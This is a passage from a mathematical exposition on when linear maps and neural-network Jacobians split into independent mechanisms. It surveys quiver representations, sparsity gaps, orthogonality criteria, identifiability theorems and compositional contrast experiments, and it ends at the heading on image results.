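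A small change to the matrix can break up a Jordan block larger than 1 × 1. If the zero in the 2 × 2 block is replaced with a small positive number ε, the eigenvalues become λ + √ε and λ − √ε, with eigenvectors (1, √ε) and (1, −√ε). The map now splits, but along two nearly parallel lines. If ε is negative, the eigenvalues are complex and the map has no real invariant line. A 90-degree rotation of the plane also has none.

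The number of mechanisms can thus depend on whether we allow complex coordinates. A random square matrix with N rows has N different eigenvalues with probability one, so it splits completely into lines over the complex numbers. Over the real numbers, each pair of complex eigenvalues gives a plane that cannot be split further. Bergqvist and Forrester (2011), in *Rank probabilities for real random N×N×2 tensors*, cite a formula for the probability that all the eigenvalues are real when the entries are independent and normally distributed. This probability is 2 to the power −N(N − 1)/4, which is about 0.71 for N = 2 and about one in six million for N = 10.

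### Several maps that share their spaces

The choice of basis is also more constrained when several maps share the same spaces, because the same change of basis applies to all of them. *Maximum likelihood estimation for matrix normal models via quiver representations* (Derksen and Makam, 2020) studies m maps Y₁, …, Yₘ from one space to another. In the notation used here, a change of basis turns them into QY₁P⁻¹, …, QYₘP⁻¹, with the same P and Q for every map. A simultaneous split is a choice of P and Q that puts all the maps into block form with the same groups of inputs and outputs.

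Stacking the matrices gives a three-way array of numbers, called a tensor. Brooksbank (2024), in *Detecting Sparsity Patterns in Tensor Data*, points out that tensors seldom come in coordinates that show their blocks, so the main task is to find the right basis changes. The paper's algorithms recovered blocks from synthetic tensors whose coordinates had been deliberately scrambled.

Mathematicians describe arrangements of this kind with a quiver, a directed graph in which each dot stands for a space and each arrow for a linear map. A representation of the quiver assigns a specific space to each dot and a specific map to each arrow. Every space gets one change of basis, which applies to all the arrows that start or end there. A map between two different spaces is drawn as two dots joined by an arrow, and a map from a space to itself as one dot with a loop. A split divides a representation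 into smaller ones, and a representation is indecomposable if we cannot split it further. This theory also counts an idle input or an idle output as a piece, although neither is a mechanism in the sense used so far.

Adding a map can leave a complete split possible if it also adds a space. This happens in a chain of spaces, where each map acts on the output of the previous one. *Cluster algebras, quiver representations and triangulated categories* lists all the indecomposable pieces of a chain. Each piece has one coordinate in every space along an unbroken stretch of the chain, and each map within the stretch carries that coordinate to the next space unchanged. A chain of n spaces has n(n + 1)/2 kinds of piece. If A maps the first of three spaces to the second and B maps the second to the third, the number of pieces that run through all three is the rank of BA. The number that start in the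 first space and stop in the second is the rank of A minus the rank of BA. So a stack of linear layers with nothing between them always splits completely if every basis is free, and only the ranks of the maps and their products survive the changes of basis.

By the Krull–Schmidt theorem (Krause calls it the Krull–Remak–Schmidt theorem), every representation of any quiver on finite-dimensional spaces splits into indecomposable pieces, and any two such splits contain the same pieces the same number of times, up to isomorphism. Two pieces are isomorphic when a change of basis turns the matrices of one into those of the other. Krause proves this uniqueness with a formula that computes how often each piece occurs without referring to a particular split.

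The theorem leaves open which subspaces the pieces occupy. For example, the identity map on a plane splits along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and equally well along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both splits have two pieces, each with one input, one output and a weight of one. Two analysts would agree about the number of mechanisms and the form of each, but could disagree about every direction. This result is weaker than the one for fixed outputs, where the analysts must also find the same groups of outputs.

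The reason is that one piece may be tilted towards another. Suppose a representation splits into pieces A and B, and a nonzero φ sends vectors of A linearly to vectors of B, with the same result whether we apply φ before or after the representation's maps. We can then replace each vector a in A with a + φ(a). These tilted vectors form a piece with the same structure as A, and together with B they still make up the whole representation. If no nonzero φ exists in either direction, tilting is impossible and the subspaces are fixed. For a map from a space to itself, this explains why different eigenvalues fix the eigenspaces, while a repeated eigenvalue leaves a choice of pieces.

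Compatible transformations can also be used to test for a split. For m maps Yᵢ between two spaces, they are pairs of square matrices G and H with GYᵢ = YᵢH for every i. These equations are linear in the entries of G and H, so a computer can solve them. If the maps split, one solution keeps the coordinates of one piece and sets all the others to zero. For the converse, Krause uses Fitting's lemma. If we apply a solution repeatedly, the part of each space that it can still reach eventually stops shrinking. This part and the vectors that have gone to zero together make up the representation, so they give a split unless one of them contains only the zero vector. If every solution is either invertible or becomes zero after enough repetitions, the maps do not split.

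Other work allows only one rotation for all the spaces. *Failure of the simultaneous block diagonalization technique applied to complete and cluster synchronization of random networks* (2021) looks for a single rotation that puts several square matrices into the same blocks, to break a system of coupled equations into simpler ones. It reports that the technique fails on random networks. This can easily happen with two random symmetric matrices. A rotation can make the first matrix diagonal, but that matrix's distinct eigenvalues fix the axes, and in those axes the second matrix generally has no zeros.

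The search can succeed when the matrices come from something structured. In *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) consider functions that become sums of simpler functions only after a rotation of their inputs. They first apply the singular value decomposition to the first derivatives to remove directions along which the function does not change. They then look for a single rotation that splits all the matrices of second derivatives taken at many points. In one example, a sum of two sine waves looks inseparable because each wave runs diagonally across the input axes, but a 45-degree rotation makes each wave depend on its own input.

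### One map, two maps and three

How many maps does it take before a split becomes informative, if both bases are free? Derksen and Makam answer this for generic maps over the complex numbers, meaning all maps except special cases that random numbers produce with probability zero. Let each of the m matrices have p rows and q columns, and let d be the greatest common divisor of p and q. The answer depends on the number

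p² + q² − mpq.

The two basis changes have p² + q² entries between them, and the m maps have mpq. If the difference p² + q² − mpq is negative, the maps have more entries than the basis changes can adjust, and generic maps do not split. If it is zero or d², where d is the greatest common divisor of p and q, generic maps split into d pieces, each with p/d outputs and q/d inputs. In all other cases, the pieces have at least two different shapes. The formula came from Derksen and Makam's work on how many samples are needed to fit a certain statistical model to matrix-valued data.

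For n × n matrices, the number is n² for one map, zero for two and −n² for three. One or two generic maps therefore split into n pieces, each with one input and one output, but three generic maps do not split at all when n is at least two.

We can see why by fixing the bases one map at a time. A generic first map is invertible, so we can choose the output basis that turns it into the identity. To keep it the identity, any further change of basis must be the same on both sides. The second map is now a map from a space to itself, with matrix Y₁⁻¹Y₂ in the original coordinates, and its n different eigenvalues give n lines of eigenvectors. These lines are fixed, unlike the directions for a single map, and no further change of basis alters the eigenvalues. If we choose basis vectors along these lines, we can only rescale them. Rescaling cannot turn a nonzero entry into zero, and a generic third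 matrix has no zero entries in this basis, so its graph is connected and the three maps cannot split together.

Real matrices again behave differently. Bergqvist and Forrester compute the probability that two random N × N matrices split completely without complex numbers. The probability is π/4 (about 0.79) for N = 2, 1/2 for N = 3, 1/9 for N = 5 and about 1 in 12,000 for N = 10. The expected number of real eigenvalues is close to √(πN/2) for large N, so a pair of random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices should have about 40 pieces with one input and one output. The other 960 or so dimensions form about 480 pieces with two inputs and two outputs.

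The shape of the matrices matters as well as their number. Two generic 3 × 2 maps do not split, because 9 + 4 − 12 = 1 and d = 1, which gives only one piece. Two generic 4 × 2 maps split into two pieces, each with one input and two outputs. If we pair M with almost any second map K of the same size, any two independent input directions v₁ and v₂ give such a split. The first piece writes to the plane spanned by Mv₁ and Kv₁, and the second to the plane spanned by Mv₂ and Kv₂. Having K therefore does not help us identify the original inputs x₁ and x₂. A generic third map would rule out every split, since 16 + 4 − 24 is negative.

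An analyst can work out these results without looking at the weights. *The QuiverTools package for SageMath and Julia* (2025), which describes software for such calculations, states Kac's general theorem that, for generic maps, the sizes of the pieces depend only on the quiver and the dimensions of its spaces. A split of the generic kind is therefore no sign that training has organised the weights. Three large square matrices that split together would be such a sign, because random ones almost never do.

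Finding such a split is easier than classifying the pieces it might contain. For pairs of maps, Krause gives Kronecker's complete list of indecomposable pieces. For three or more, the classification is "wild", meaning it would include the classification for every other quiver. *Algorithms for Simultaneous Block Triangularization and Block Diagonalization of Sets of Matrices* (2021) shows that one can still split a given set of square matrices without such a list, and its second algorithm gives the finest block-diagonal form.

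The table compares the allowed changes of basis. Its last column gives the result for random matrices, as a baseline for trained ones. Here r is the rank and n is the size of a square matrix.

| Allowed changes of basis | What survives | Result for random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling of coordinates | The positions of the zeros | One mechanism |
| Any input basis, fixed output coordinates | The rank of every group of outputs, and so the finest grouping of outputs | One mechanism if there are more outputs than inputs, otherwise one per output |
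| Rotations of inputs and outputs | The singular values, and the singular directions where the values differ | r rank-one components |
| Any basis, but the same one for inputs and outputs | The eigenvalues, the sizes of the Jordan blocks and the eigenspaces | n lines over the complex numbers, lines and planes over the real numbers |
| Any input basis and any output basis, one map | The rank | r mechanisms with no preferred directions |
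| The same, shared by two square maps | The pieces up to isomorphism, including the eigenvalues of Y₁⁻¹Y₂ if Y₁ is invertible | n pieces over the complex numbers, fewer in most cases over the real numbers |
| The same, shared by three square maps | The pieces up to isomorphism | One piece |

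## What if mechanisms share some outputs?

A single shared output can make the rank condition fail. Take the matrix T with rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Input 1 alone determines outputs 1 and 2, and input 2 alone determines outputs 4 and 5, but output 3 is the sum of both inputs. T is already in reduced form, with outputs 1 and 4 as the coordinates, and output 3 connects its graph, so no input basis can split it. T therefore fails the condition just as a random matrix of the same size does, even though four of T's five outputs each depend on only one input.

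Matthes and colleagues point out that shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion in images also violate their Type D independence, because each makes a pixel depend on two objects. They therefore propose weaker criteria that let mechanisms share outputs. Under these criteria, a split only sorts the inputs into groups, and each mechanism consists of the matrix columns for one group. An input basis is aligned with the split if every basis direction combines inputs from only one group, and mixed otherwise. The output coordinates stay fixed, as they did for the rank condition.

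### Overlap without inclusion

Type M independence (M for mutual non-inclusion) lets the supports of two columns from different mechanisms overlap, as long as neither support contains the other. T meets this criterion because its columns have supports {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. In an image, the criterion fails if an object is visible only as a reflection in another object, since every pixel the reflected object affects also depends on the other object.

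A change of basis inside a mechanism never breaks Type D independence, but it can break Type M independence. In the matrix U, on the left below, let inputs 1 and 2 form one mechanism and input 3 another:

```
        in1  in2  in3                new1  in2  in3
out1     1    0    0         out1     1     0    0
out2     1    0    0         out2     1     0    0
out3     1    0    1         out3     1     0    1
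out4     1    0    2         out4     1     0    2
out5     0    1    2         out5     1     1    2
out6     0    1    1         out6     1     1    1
out7     0    1    0         out7     1     1    0
out8     0    1    0         out8     1     1    0
```

Input 3 shares two of its four outputs with input 1 and the other two with input 2, so no support contains another and U passes. The matrix on the right replaces the direction (1, 0, 0) with (1, 1, 0), which lies in the same mechanism. The new column has no zeros, so its support contains input 3's support and the criterion fails. The left-hand matrix has three mechanisms when divided as far as Type M allows, and the right-hand matrix has one.

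If any input basis were allowed, the criterion would be trivial, because every matrix of full column rank, even a random one, would split into single inputs. Column reduction gives each column of such a matrix an output to which no other column contributes, so no column's support can lie inside another's. Matthes and colleagues therefore define Type M only for inputs whose coordinates are fixed in advance.

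Even then, they need further assumptions to prove that two descriptions of the same map have the same mechanisms. The second description must have no more nonzero entries than the first, and entries must never cancel when columns are combined, so the new column must be nonzero wherever any of the old ones is. They expect this to hold for sufficiently nonlinear functions, but linear maps can easily violate it.

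### The sparsity gap

Type S independence is defined by comparing whole bases. A split is Type S independent if the matrix has more nonzero entries in its sparsest mixed basis than in its sparsest aligned basis. The difference between the two counts is the sparsity gap.

An aligned basis can only rescale or swap the two inputs, so T's matrix always has six nonzero entries in such a basis. A mixed basis has at least one direction (a, c) with both numbers nonzero, and T maps it to (a, a, a + c, c, c). Only the middle entry can be zero, so this column has at least four nonzero entries. The other column has at least three, so the total is at least seven. The directions (1, −1) and (1, 0) reach that total, with columns (1, 1, 0, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). T therefore has a sparsity gap of one, even though it does not split under the rank condition.

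The gap is the same whichever input basis the matrix is given in, because the comparison covers every input basis. In the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), T has the rows (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0), (1, −1) and (1, −1), with nine nonzero entries. An analyst with only this version could still recover the original inputs, up to order and scale, by finding the sparsest basis. Whenever a split has a gap, every input basis that gives the matrix the fewest nonzero entries is aligned with the split.

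The matrix N, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), has no gap. Its columns have four nonzero entries in total. Replacing the direction (0, 1) with (1, −1) changes the second column from (0, 1, 1) to (1, −1, 0), which also has two nonzero entries. Three different bases give the same total of four, so counting nonzero entries does not identify a single best basis.

A lemma in Gottlieb and Neylon's *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem* (2010) explains both results. A basis is as sparse as possible exactly when no combination of its columns has fewer nonzero entries than one of the columns it combines. The same reasoning gives a test for the gap when each mechanism has one input. Every mixed column must have more nonzero entries than each column it combines. If a mixed column had only as many as one of them, replacing that column with it would give an equally sparse mixed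 basis.

Matthes and colleagues also give a rule that depends only on the supports. Mechanisms with one input each have a sparsity gap if each shares less than half of its outputs with the others. This holds because mixing columns can cancel an entry of any one of them only where another is also nonzero. Each of the other columns has more unshared outputs than shared ones, and its unshared outputs cannot cancel, so it adds more nonzero entries than it removes.

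The limit of one half cannot be raised, because N, whose columns share one of their two outputs, has no gap. But some mechanisms share more than half of their outputs and still have a gap. In one of the paper's examples, two columns each have six nonzero entries, four of them at shared outputs. The ratio between the columns differs at each shared output, so a mixed column can cancel only one of the four. It therefore has at least seven nonzero entries, more than either original column.

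No similarly simple rule covers mechanisms with several inputs, because changing the basis within a mechanism can also make it sparser. One mechanism in the paper has the columns (−1, 1, 1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 2, 1, −1) on the five outputs it uses. No two of its rows are parallel, so any direction makes at most one of these outputs zero, and every basis has at least eight nonzero entries. The two columns above have exactly eight, and so does the basis formed by their sum, (0, 1, 3, 1, 2), and the second column. Because these bases tie, the mechanism is irreducible under Type S. In the full example, it shares two outputs with another two-input mechanism. Any direction that mixes the two mechanisms has at least five nonzero outputs, whereas the best aligned basis needs at most four per column, so the split between them has a gap.

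### Pairs that pass while the whole fails

Types D and M compare mechanisms two at a time, so a split passes if every pair does. This shortcut fails for Type S, as Matthes and colleagues show with three one-input mechanisms:

```
        in1  in2  in3
out1     1    0   −1
out2     1    0    0
out3    −1    1    0
out4     0    1    0
out5     0   −1    1
out6     0    0    1
```

Each column has three nonzero entries and shares one output with each of the others. Any two columns satisfy the less-than-half rule, and combining them gives at least four nonzero entries. But the shared outputs cancel in the sum of all three columns, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), leaving only three nonzero entries. This sum can replace any of the three columns, so four bases tie at nine nonzero entries and the sparsity gap is zero. The less-than-half rule does not prevent this tie because each column shares two of its three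 outputs with the other two columns taken together.

All four bases also satisfy Type M, so the example shows why the uniqueness result for that criterion has to exclude cancellation.

Changing the −1 in the top row to 1 restores the gap. No combination of all three columns then cancels all the shared outputs, so every such combination has at least four nonzero entries. The two matrices have the same supports, so supports alone do not always determine whether a gap exists.

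### Why the sparsest basis is hard to find

Column reduction finds the mechanisms of the rank condition quickly, but no comparably fast method is known for the sparsity gap. Gottlieb and Neylon study the underlying problem of multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix so that the product has as few nonzero entries as possible. They credit a 1983 thesis by McCormick with proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of nonzero entries is achievable. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Gottlieb and Neylon add that, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a certain factor of the optimum. This factor grows with the size of the matrix, faster than any power of the size's logarithm.

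A greedy method finds the sparsest basis if one can carry out its steps. It starts with the direction whose column has the fewest nonzero entries, then repeatedly adds the sparsest direction independent of those already chosen until the basis is complete. Each step is a hard search. For n inputs, the candidates are the directions that make n − 1 independent outputs zero. With 20 inputs and 40 outputs, there are about 131 billion sets of 19 outputs to try. A common shortcut is to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead of the number of nonzero entries. Gottlieb and Neylon give conditions under which this finds the optimum, but in general it may not. Matthes and colleagues also call the gap intractable to optimise, and train their models with a smoother substitute called compositional contrast.

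These results concern the worst case, and a matrix with a large gap might be much easier. A gap would also be worth finding, because random matrices with more outputs than inputs have neither a sparsity gap nor a split under the rank condition. Gottlieb and Neylon note that column reduction leaves (m − n + 1)n nonzero entries in a random matrix with m outputs and n inputs, and that no other basis leaves fewer. When m > n, different choices of the reduced coordinates give different bases with this same number of nonzero entries, and no split is aligned with all of them, so there is no sparsity gap.

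Noise destroys an exact gap as easily as an exact split. If we add small random numbers to every entry of T, its sparsest bases have eight nonzero entries instead of six, and the gap disappears.

### Perpendicular columns

Independence can also be defined by orthogonality instead of by counting zeros. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a room where several people speak at once and several microphones record them. Each speaker's position determines how their voice reaches the microphones, and no speaker's position has been adjusted to suit another's. The paper expresses this lack of adjustment as a condition on the Jacobian, whose columns each describe the influence of one source. These columns should be orthogonal.

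The score for violations is the sum of the logarithms of the columns' lengths minus the logarithm of the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. That volume equals the product of the lengths when the columns are perpendicular and is smaller otherwise, so the score is zero for perpendicular columns and positive for all others. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) describes the score as a measure of how far JᵀJ, the matrix of inner products between the columns of the Jacobian J, is from diagonal. This form also applies when there are more outputs than inputs.

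Independence is linked to right angles because two directions drawn independently at random in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) proves a version of this for smoothed piecewise linear functions whose Jacobian columns are drawn independently from a distribution with no preferred direction. But the same fact weakens the criterion as evidence, because a random matrix with many more outputs than inputs also has nearly perpendicular columns, and its columns are still nearly perpendicular after we rotate its inputs.

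Gresele and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we rotate the outputs or reorder and rescale the inputs. Orthogonality can therefore be useful when the output coordinates have no special meaning and the other criteria do not apply. But orthogonality alone cannot determine the input basis. If the columns of a matrix are perpendicular, we can rescale the inputs so that every column has length one. Any rotation of the rescaled inputs then gives another set of perpendicular columns, and most of these rotations mix the mechanisms.

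Orthogonality can also conflict with sparsity. The columns of T, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), are not perpendicular, because they share one output and their inner product is 1. In the mixed directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the columns become (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), which are perpendicular. Requiring perpendicular columns would therefore rule out the original basis, where the matrix has six nonzero entries, in favor of the mixed one, where it has nine.

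*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the ambiguity with a picture of the sky. If one factor controls the left half and another controls the right half in the same way, an analyst could just as well divide the sky into an upper and a lower half. The paper proves that a second image can resolve the ambiguity if the sizes of the factors' effects change by different proportions between the two images. A linear map has the same Jacobian at every input, so a second input can't resolve the ambiguity. A second linear map that takes the same inputs could, if its columns were perpendicular in the same basis but had different relative lengths.

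Leemann and colleagues tested the condition on two sets of synthetic images, after mixing the factors with a random matrix. In the first set, three bars change brightness and a fourth moves, so the factors affect separate pixels, but the relative sizes of their effects never change. A search for disjoint effects recovered the factors perfectly, while a search for perpendicular effects failed. In the second set, a single bar changes colour and width and moves up and down. The effects overlap but are perpendicular, and their relative sizes vary. Only the search for perpendicular effects recovered these factors.

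Gresele and colleagues get the missing information from the data. They assume that the sources are statistically independent and use orthogonality to rule out false solutions that this assumption allows. They do not prove that the combination always identifies the true sources, but it recovered them well in their experiments.

### Which criteria imply which

Matthes and colleagues include orthogonality in their comparison as Type O. The table shows how all four criteria apply to small matrices, with each displayed input treated as a separate mechanism. M is the earlier matrix with rows (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3).

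| Criterion | M | T | N | Rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports (Type D) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sparsity gap (Type S) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No support contains another (Type M) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpendicular columns (Type O) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Type D is the strongest criterion and implies the other three. When supports are disjoint, no support contains another, every inner product between mechanisms is zero, and mixing can only add nonzero entries. (Type D also implies the paper's criteria for higher derivatives, but every linear map satisfies those, because its second derivatives are zero.)

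Type S implies Type M only in the sparsest aligned basis. If a column's support in this basis contained that of a column from another mechanism, subtracting a suitable multiple of the second column from the first would cancel at least one entry and add none. This would give a mixed basis with fewer nonzero entries, which contradicts the sparsity gap. The implication can fail in other aligned bases. For U, every direction that mixes input 3 with the other two has at least five nonzero outputs, while the original columns have four each, so the split has a sparsity gap. But the right-hand version of U, which is aligned but less sparse, violates Type M.

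The same subtraction works inside a mechanism, so in the sparsest basis Type M splits every mechanism into single inputs. (The paper's appendix has "cannot be Type M reducible" here, but the argument shows "cannot be Type M irreducible".) Type M can therefore identify a mechanism with several inputs only if something other than sparsity determines the basis.

The same map can split into more mechanisms under a criterion that allows more sharing. For example, T is one irreducible mechanism under Type D but splits into two under Type S. Matthes and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which Type S allows stronger interactions between mechanisms but requires each mechanism to be more tightly connected internally.

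## Do the results carry over to nonlinear functions?

A smooth nonlinear function behaves almost like a linear map near any one input. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, so we can apply the earlier tests to it at each input. The results may differ between inputs.

For example, the function with outputs x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x₂, x₁). At most inputs, both entries of the third row are nonzero, so no input basis splits the matrix, as with N. But at the input (0, 4), the third row is (4, 0), a multiple of the first row, so outputs 1 and 3 form one mechanism and output 2 another. At (4, 0), output 3 is grouped with output 2 instead.

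Brady and colleagues require the Jacobian to split at every input. The groups of input variables must stay the same from one input to the next, but the groups of outputs can change. In images, for example, the groups of pixels change as objects move.

Nonlinear functions also let the analyst redescribe the inputs in more ways than a change of basis does. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a function f produces the data from inputs z, then for any invertible function v, f(v(·)) produces the same data from the inputs v⁻¹(z). These new inputs can mix the old ones in complicated, nonlinear ways, and no one can tell from the data alone which inputs are the original ones.

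### When two descriptions must agree

A factor here is a group of a function's inputs, such as the position and colour of one ball. A criterion makes the factors identifiable if any two descriptions that fit the data and satisfy the criterion have the same factors, up to reordering and invertible changes within each factor. The two descriptions may use different axes, or even curved coordinates, for a ball's position, but neither may mix the positions of two balls.

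Matthes and colleagues prove such a result for Type D independence, in which no output responds to two factors at once. The true function g and the learned function ĝ must both be smooth and locally invertible, and ĝ must be able to produce every observation that g can. The two functions must also have the same number of factors, independent under Type D at every point, and the true factors must be irreducible. The theorem assumes almost nothing about how often different inputs occur, so it still applies when, for example, a cup and a table usually appear together.

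Because the two functions produce the same observations, there is a function v near each point that translates learned inputs into true ones, so that ĝ(z) = g(v(z)). The chain rule then gives

Jacobian of ĝ = (Jacobian of g) · (Jacobian of v).

The Jacobian of v is invertible, so at each point the learned matrix is the true matrix after a change of input basis, as in the linear problem.

Now suppose two learned factors both move the same true factor. Because v is invertible, the directions in which the learned factors move it span its whole space, so we can choose a basis with some directions from one learned factor and the rest from the others. Directions from different learned factors never affect the same output, and the other true factors cannot mask an overlap because they affect different outputs. The basis therefore divides the true factor into parts with disjoint outputs, which contradicts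 irreducibility. If the true factor is one-dimensional, both learned factors move it along the same line and change the same outputs, which Type D independence forbids.

Each true factor therefore responds to exactly one learned factor at each point. This pairing stays the same at nearby points, because a small change cannot turn an invertible block of the Jacobian into zeros.

A linear example shows why the proof needs irreducibility. Let the outputs be x₁, 2x₁, x₂, 3x₂, x₃ and 4x₃. One description groups x₁ with x₂ and keeps x₃ separate, while another groups x₂ with x₃ and keeps x₁ separate. Both have two factors with disjoint outputs, but they group x₂ with different variables. Irreducibility excludes both, since each contains a factor that splits further. If the learned description has fewer factors than the true one, the theorem still guarantees that each true factor lies inside a single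 learned factor.

### From nearby inputs to all inputs

Two decompositions can agree near every point and still disagree overall. Suppose the training images show two balls either both on the left or both on the right, with nothing in between. A model could use its first factor for the red ball in the left-hand images and for the blue ball in the right-hand ones. Lachapelle and colleagues rule this out by requiring the set of training inputs to be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path within the set joins any two inputs. In their experiments, scores fell when they trained on a disconnected set.

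A learned description can mix factors even when their possible values form a connected set. For example, the possible values of two factors, s₁ and s₂, might fill a C-shaped region, with s₁ measured horizontally. A learned description could use s₁ itself in the lower arm and a stretched version of s₁ in the upper arm. Near any point, its value depends only on s₁, but over the whole region it also depends on whether s₂ is high or low. To prevent this, Matthes and colleagues require that when any one factor is held fixed, the possible values of the others form a path-connected set.

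Their global theorem has two further main conditions. The set of true inputs must be simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. The learned function must also be a covering map. This means that every observation has a small region around it whose learned inputs form separate copies of that region, and the function maps each copy one-to-one onto the region. Together, these conditions allow the local translation between descriptions to extend consistently along every path.

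The theorem does not require the whole function to be invertible. Two identical balls produce the same image when they swap places, so every image has two possible descriptions. Matthes and colleagues apply their theorem to this case after checking that the relevant sets are connected, but the set of inputs is not simply connected, because the loop formed when one ball circles the other cannot shrink to a point without a collision. A weaker condition in their appendix covers the case, provided that each image has exactly two learned descriptions. In that case, a full circle always returns to the starting description because it amounts to two swaps.

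Occlusion is harder to handle. When a large ball completely hides a small one, many positions of the small ball give the same image, so no method can recover its position from that image. The theorem applies only to inputs where both balls are visible.

### Factors that add

Lachapelle and colleagues allow two objects to affect the same pixel if the effects add. Their additive decoders have the form

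g(s) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + …,

where each term depends on one factor. Additivity means that changing one factor never alters the effect of another, so all mixed second derivatives between factors are zero. Matthes and colleagues call this criterion Type H₂. It would allow semi-transparent objects whose colours add exactly, but generally not shadows or partial occlusion.

Every smooth function that meets the Type D criterion is additive, but some additive functions do not meet it. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes both kinds of function as having Jacobian columns with disjoint supports when each factor has one input. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample, an additive function with the four outputs z₁ᵏ + (z₂ + 1)ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, 4. Every output depends on both inputs, so the supports of the Jacobian columns overlap.

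To see how additivity can identify the factors, take two factors with one input each. The learned function is g₁(v₁) + g₂(v₂), where v₁ and v₂ may each depend on both learned inputs. If the learned function is also additive, its mixed second derivative is zero, so

0 = g₁″·(∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) + g₁′·∂₁∂₂v₁ + g₂″·(∂₁v₂)(∂₂v₂) + g₂′·∂₁∂₂v₂.

Here ∂₁ and ∂₂ are derivatives with respect to the learned inputs, and g₁′, g₁″, g₂′ and g₂″ are vectors with one entry per output. If these four vectors are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero. In particular, (∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) = 0, so at each point v₁ varies with only one learned input. The same holds for v₂.

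Lachapelle and colleagues call this independence requirement "sufficient nonlinearity". In their example with powers, it holds whenever z₁ differs from z₂ + 1, which is true for all the inputs they use. The requirement also sets a minimum number of outputs. Two factors with one input each need at least four outputs, and two balls with two coordinates each need at least ten.

The additivity criterion cannot favour one basis over another when the map is linear. The second derivatives g₁″ and g₂″ are then zero, so the terms that would force v₁ and v₂ to separate disappear. If W is linear, so is WB for every invertible B, and every linear map is additive. M, M′, N and T therefore satisfy the criterion in every input basis.

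Many networks are piecewise linear, for instance because their nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Additivity still restricts where the boundaries between regions can lie, but a test of second derivatives at individual inputs would miss this restriction.

### More complex interactions

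Some effects multiply instead of adding. For example, the brightness of a surface may be the product of its reflectance and the strength of a lamp. The mixed second derivative is then nonzero, but all third derivatives are zero. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such cases. Its principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts.

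They define an interaction of order at most n as one whose mixed derivatives of order n + 1 are zero. For n = 0 they use disjoint outputs instead, which recovers the 2023 object result, and n = 1 gives additive functions. For higher n, factors can also interact through polynomials of degree at most n. Their proofs cover n up to 2. Matthes and colleagues extend the identifiability result to every higher order. They call the condition Type Hₙ, where n is now the order of the derivatives that vanish, so the product of reflectance and lamp strength satisfies Type H₃ but not Type H₂.

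The choice of basis matters inside a factor too. Suppose a factor has inputs a and b and outputs exp(a + b) and exp(a − b). It splits if we use a + b and a − b as the inputs, because each output then depends on only one of them. In the original basis, the mixed second derivatives are never zero, so the factor seems impossible to split. Brady and colleagues (2024) deal with this by requiring the stronger internal interactions to be present after every linear change of basis within a factor. Matthes and colleagues allow the same freedom by defining irreducibility over every division of the factor's space.

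### Measuring overlap during training

Training a model for Type D independence requires a measure of how badly a function violates it. Brady and colleagues introduced one in 2023, called compositional contrast. For each output and each pair of factors, we multiply the lengths of the output's gradients with respect to the two factors, then add up the products. The total is zero exactly when no output responds to more than one factor. With each input as its own factor, M has a contrast of 0 and M′ has a contrast of 1 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 15.

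Brady and colleagues trained 180 models to reconstruct synthetic data while keeping the contrast low. The data had two, three or five factors, each with three inputs and its own 20 outputs, which a small neural network computed from the inputs. For each number of factors, they tried six weights on the contrast, with ten random starts per weight. The slot identifiability score measured how well each learned factor predicted the true factor it was matched to, minus how well it predicted any other true factor. Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast scored highly, as the theorem predicts, and those that failed to reduce the contrast scored lower. The pattern was similar when the true factors were correlated.

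They also tested three existing types of model on images of two to four simple shapes. Scores again tended to rise as reconstruction error and contrast fell, although these models had more learned inputs than the theorem permits. The extra inputs seemed to matter, because learned factors also carried information about other objects.

When true factors share outputs, the contrast cannot reach zero without losing information, but it may still reach its minimum only when the factors are kept separate. Matthes and colleagues prove this for the matrix T, whose two inputs share one of five outputs, among changes of basis that scale areas by at least a fixed amount. Without that restriction, a model could lower the contrast just by shrinking all its derivatives. For N, however, the original basis and the mixed basis (1, 0), (1, −1) have the same contrast and area, so the contrast doesn't distinguish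 them.

Matthes and colleagues tested this idea on 120 models, again with two, three or five factors of three inputs each. They used two weights on the contrast, five random starts and overlaps of 0, 5, 20 and 50 percent between neighbouring factors' outputs. With small overlaps, low contrast and low reconstruction error reliably went with good recovery of the factors. As the overlap grew, training more often settled in a poor local minimum, a solution that small adjustments cannot improve.

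At high overlap, the contrast may have its minimum in the wrong place, so training may not be the only cause of failure. With more than two factors, the nominal 50 percent setting gives the middle factors an overlap of about 66 percent, and no simple rule guarantees a sparsity gap for factors with several inputs. The experiment therefore does not show how often the minimum is misplaced.

### Results on images

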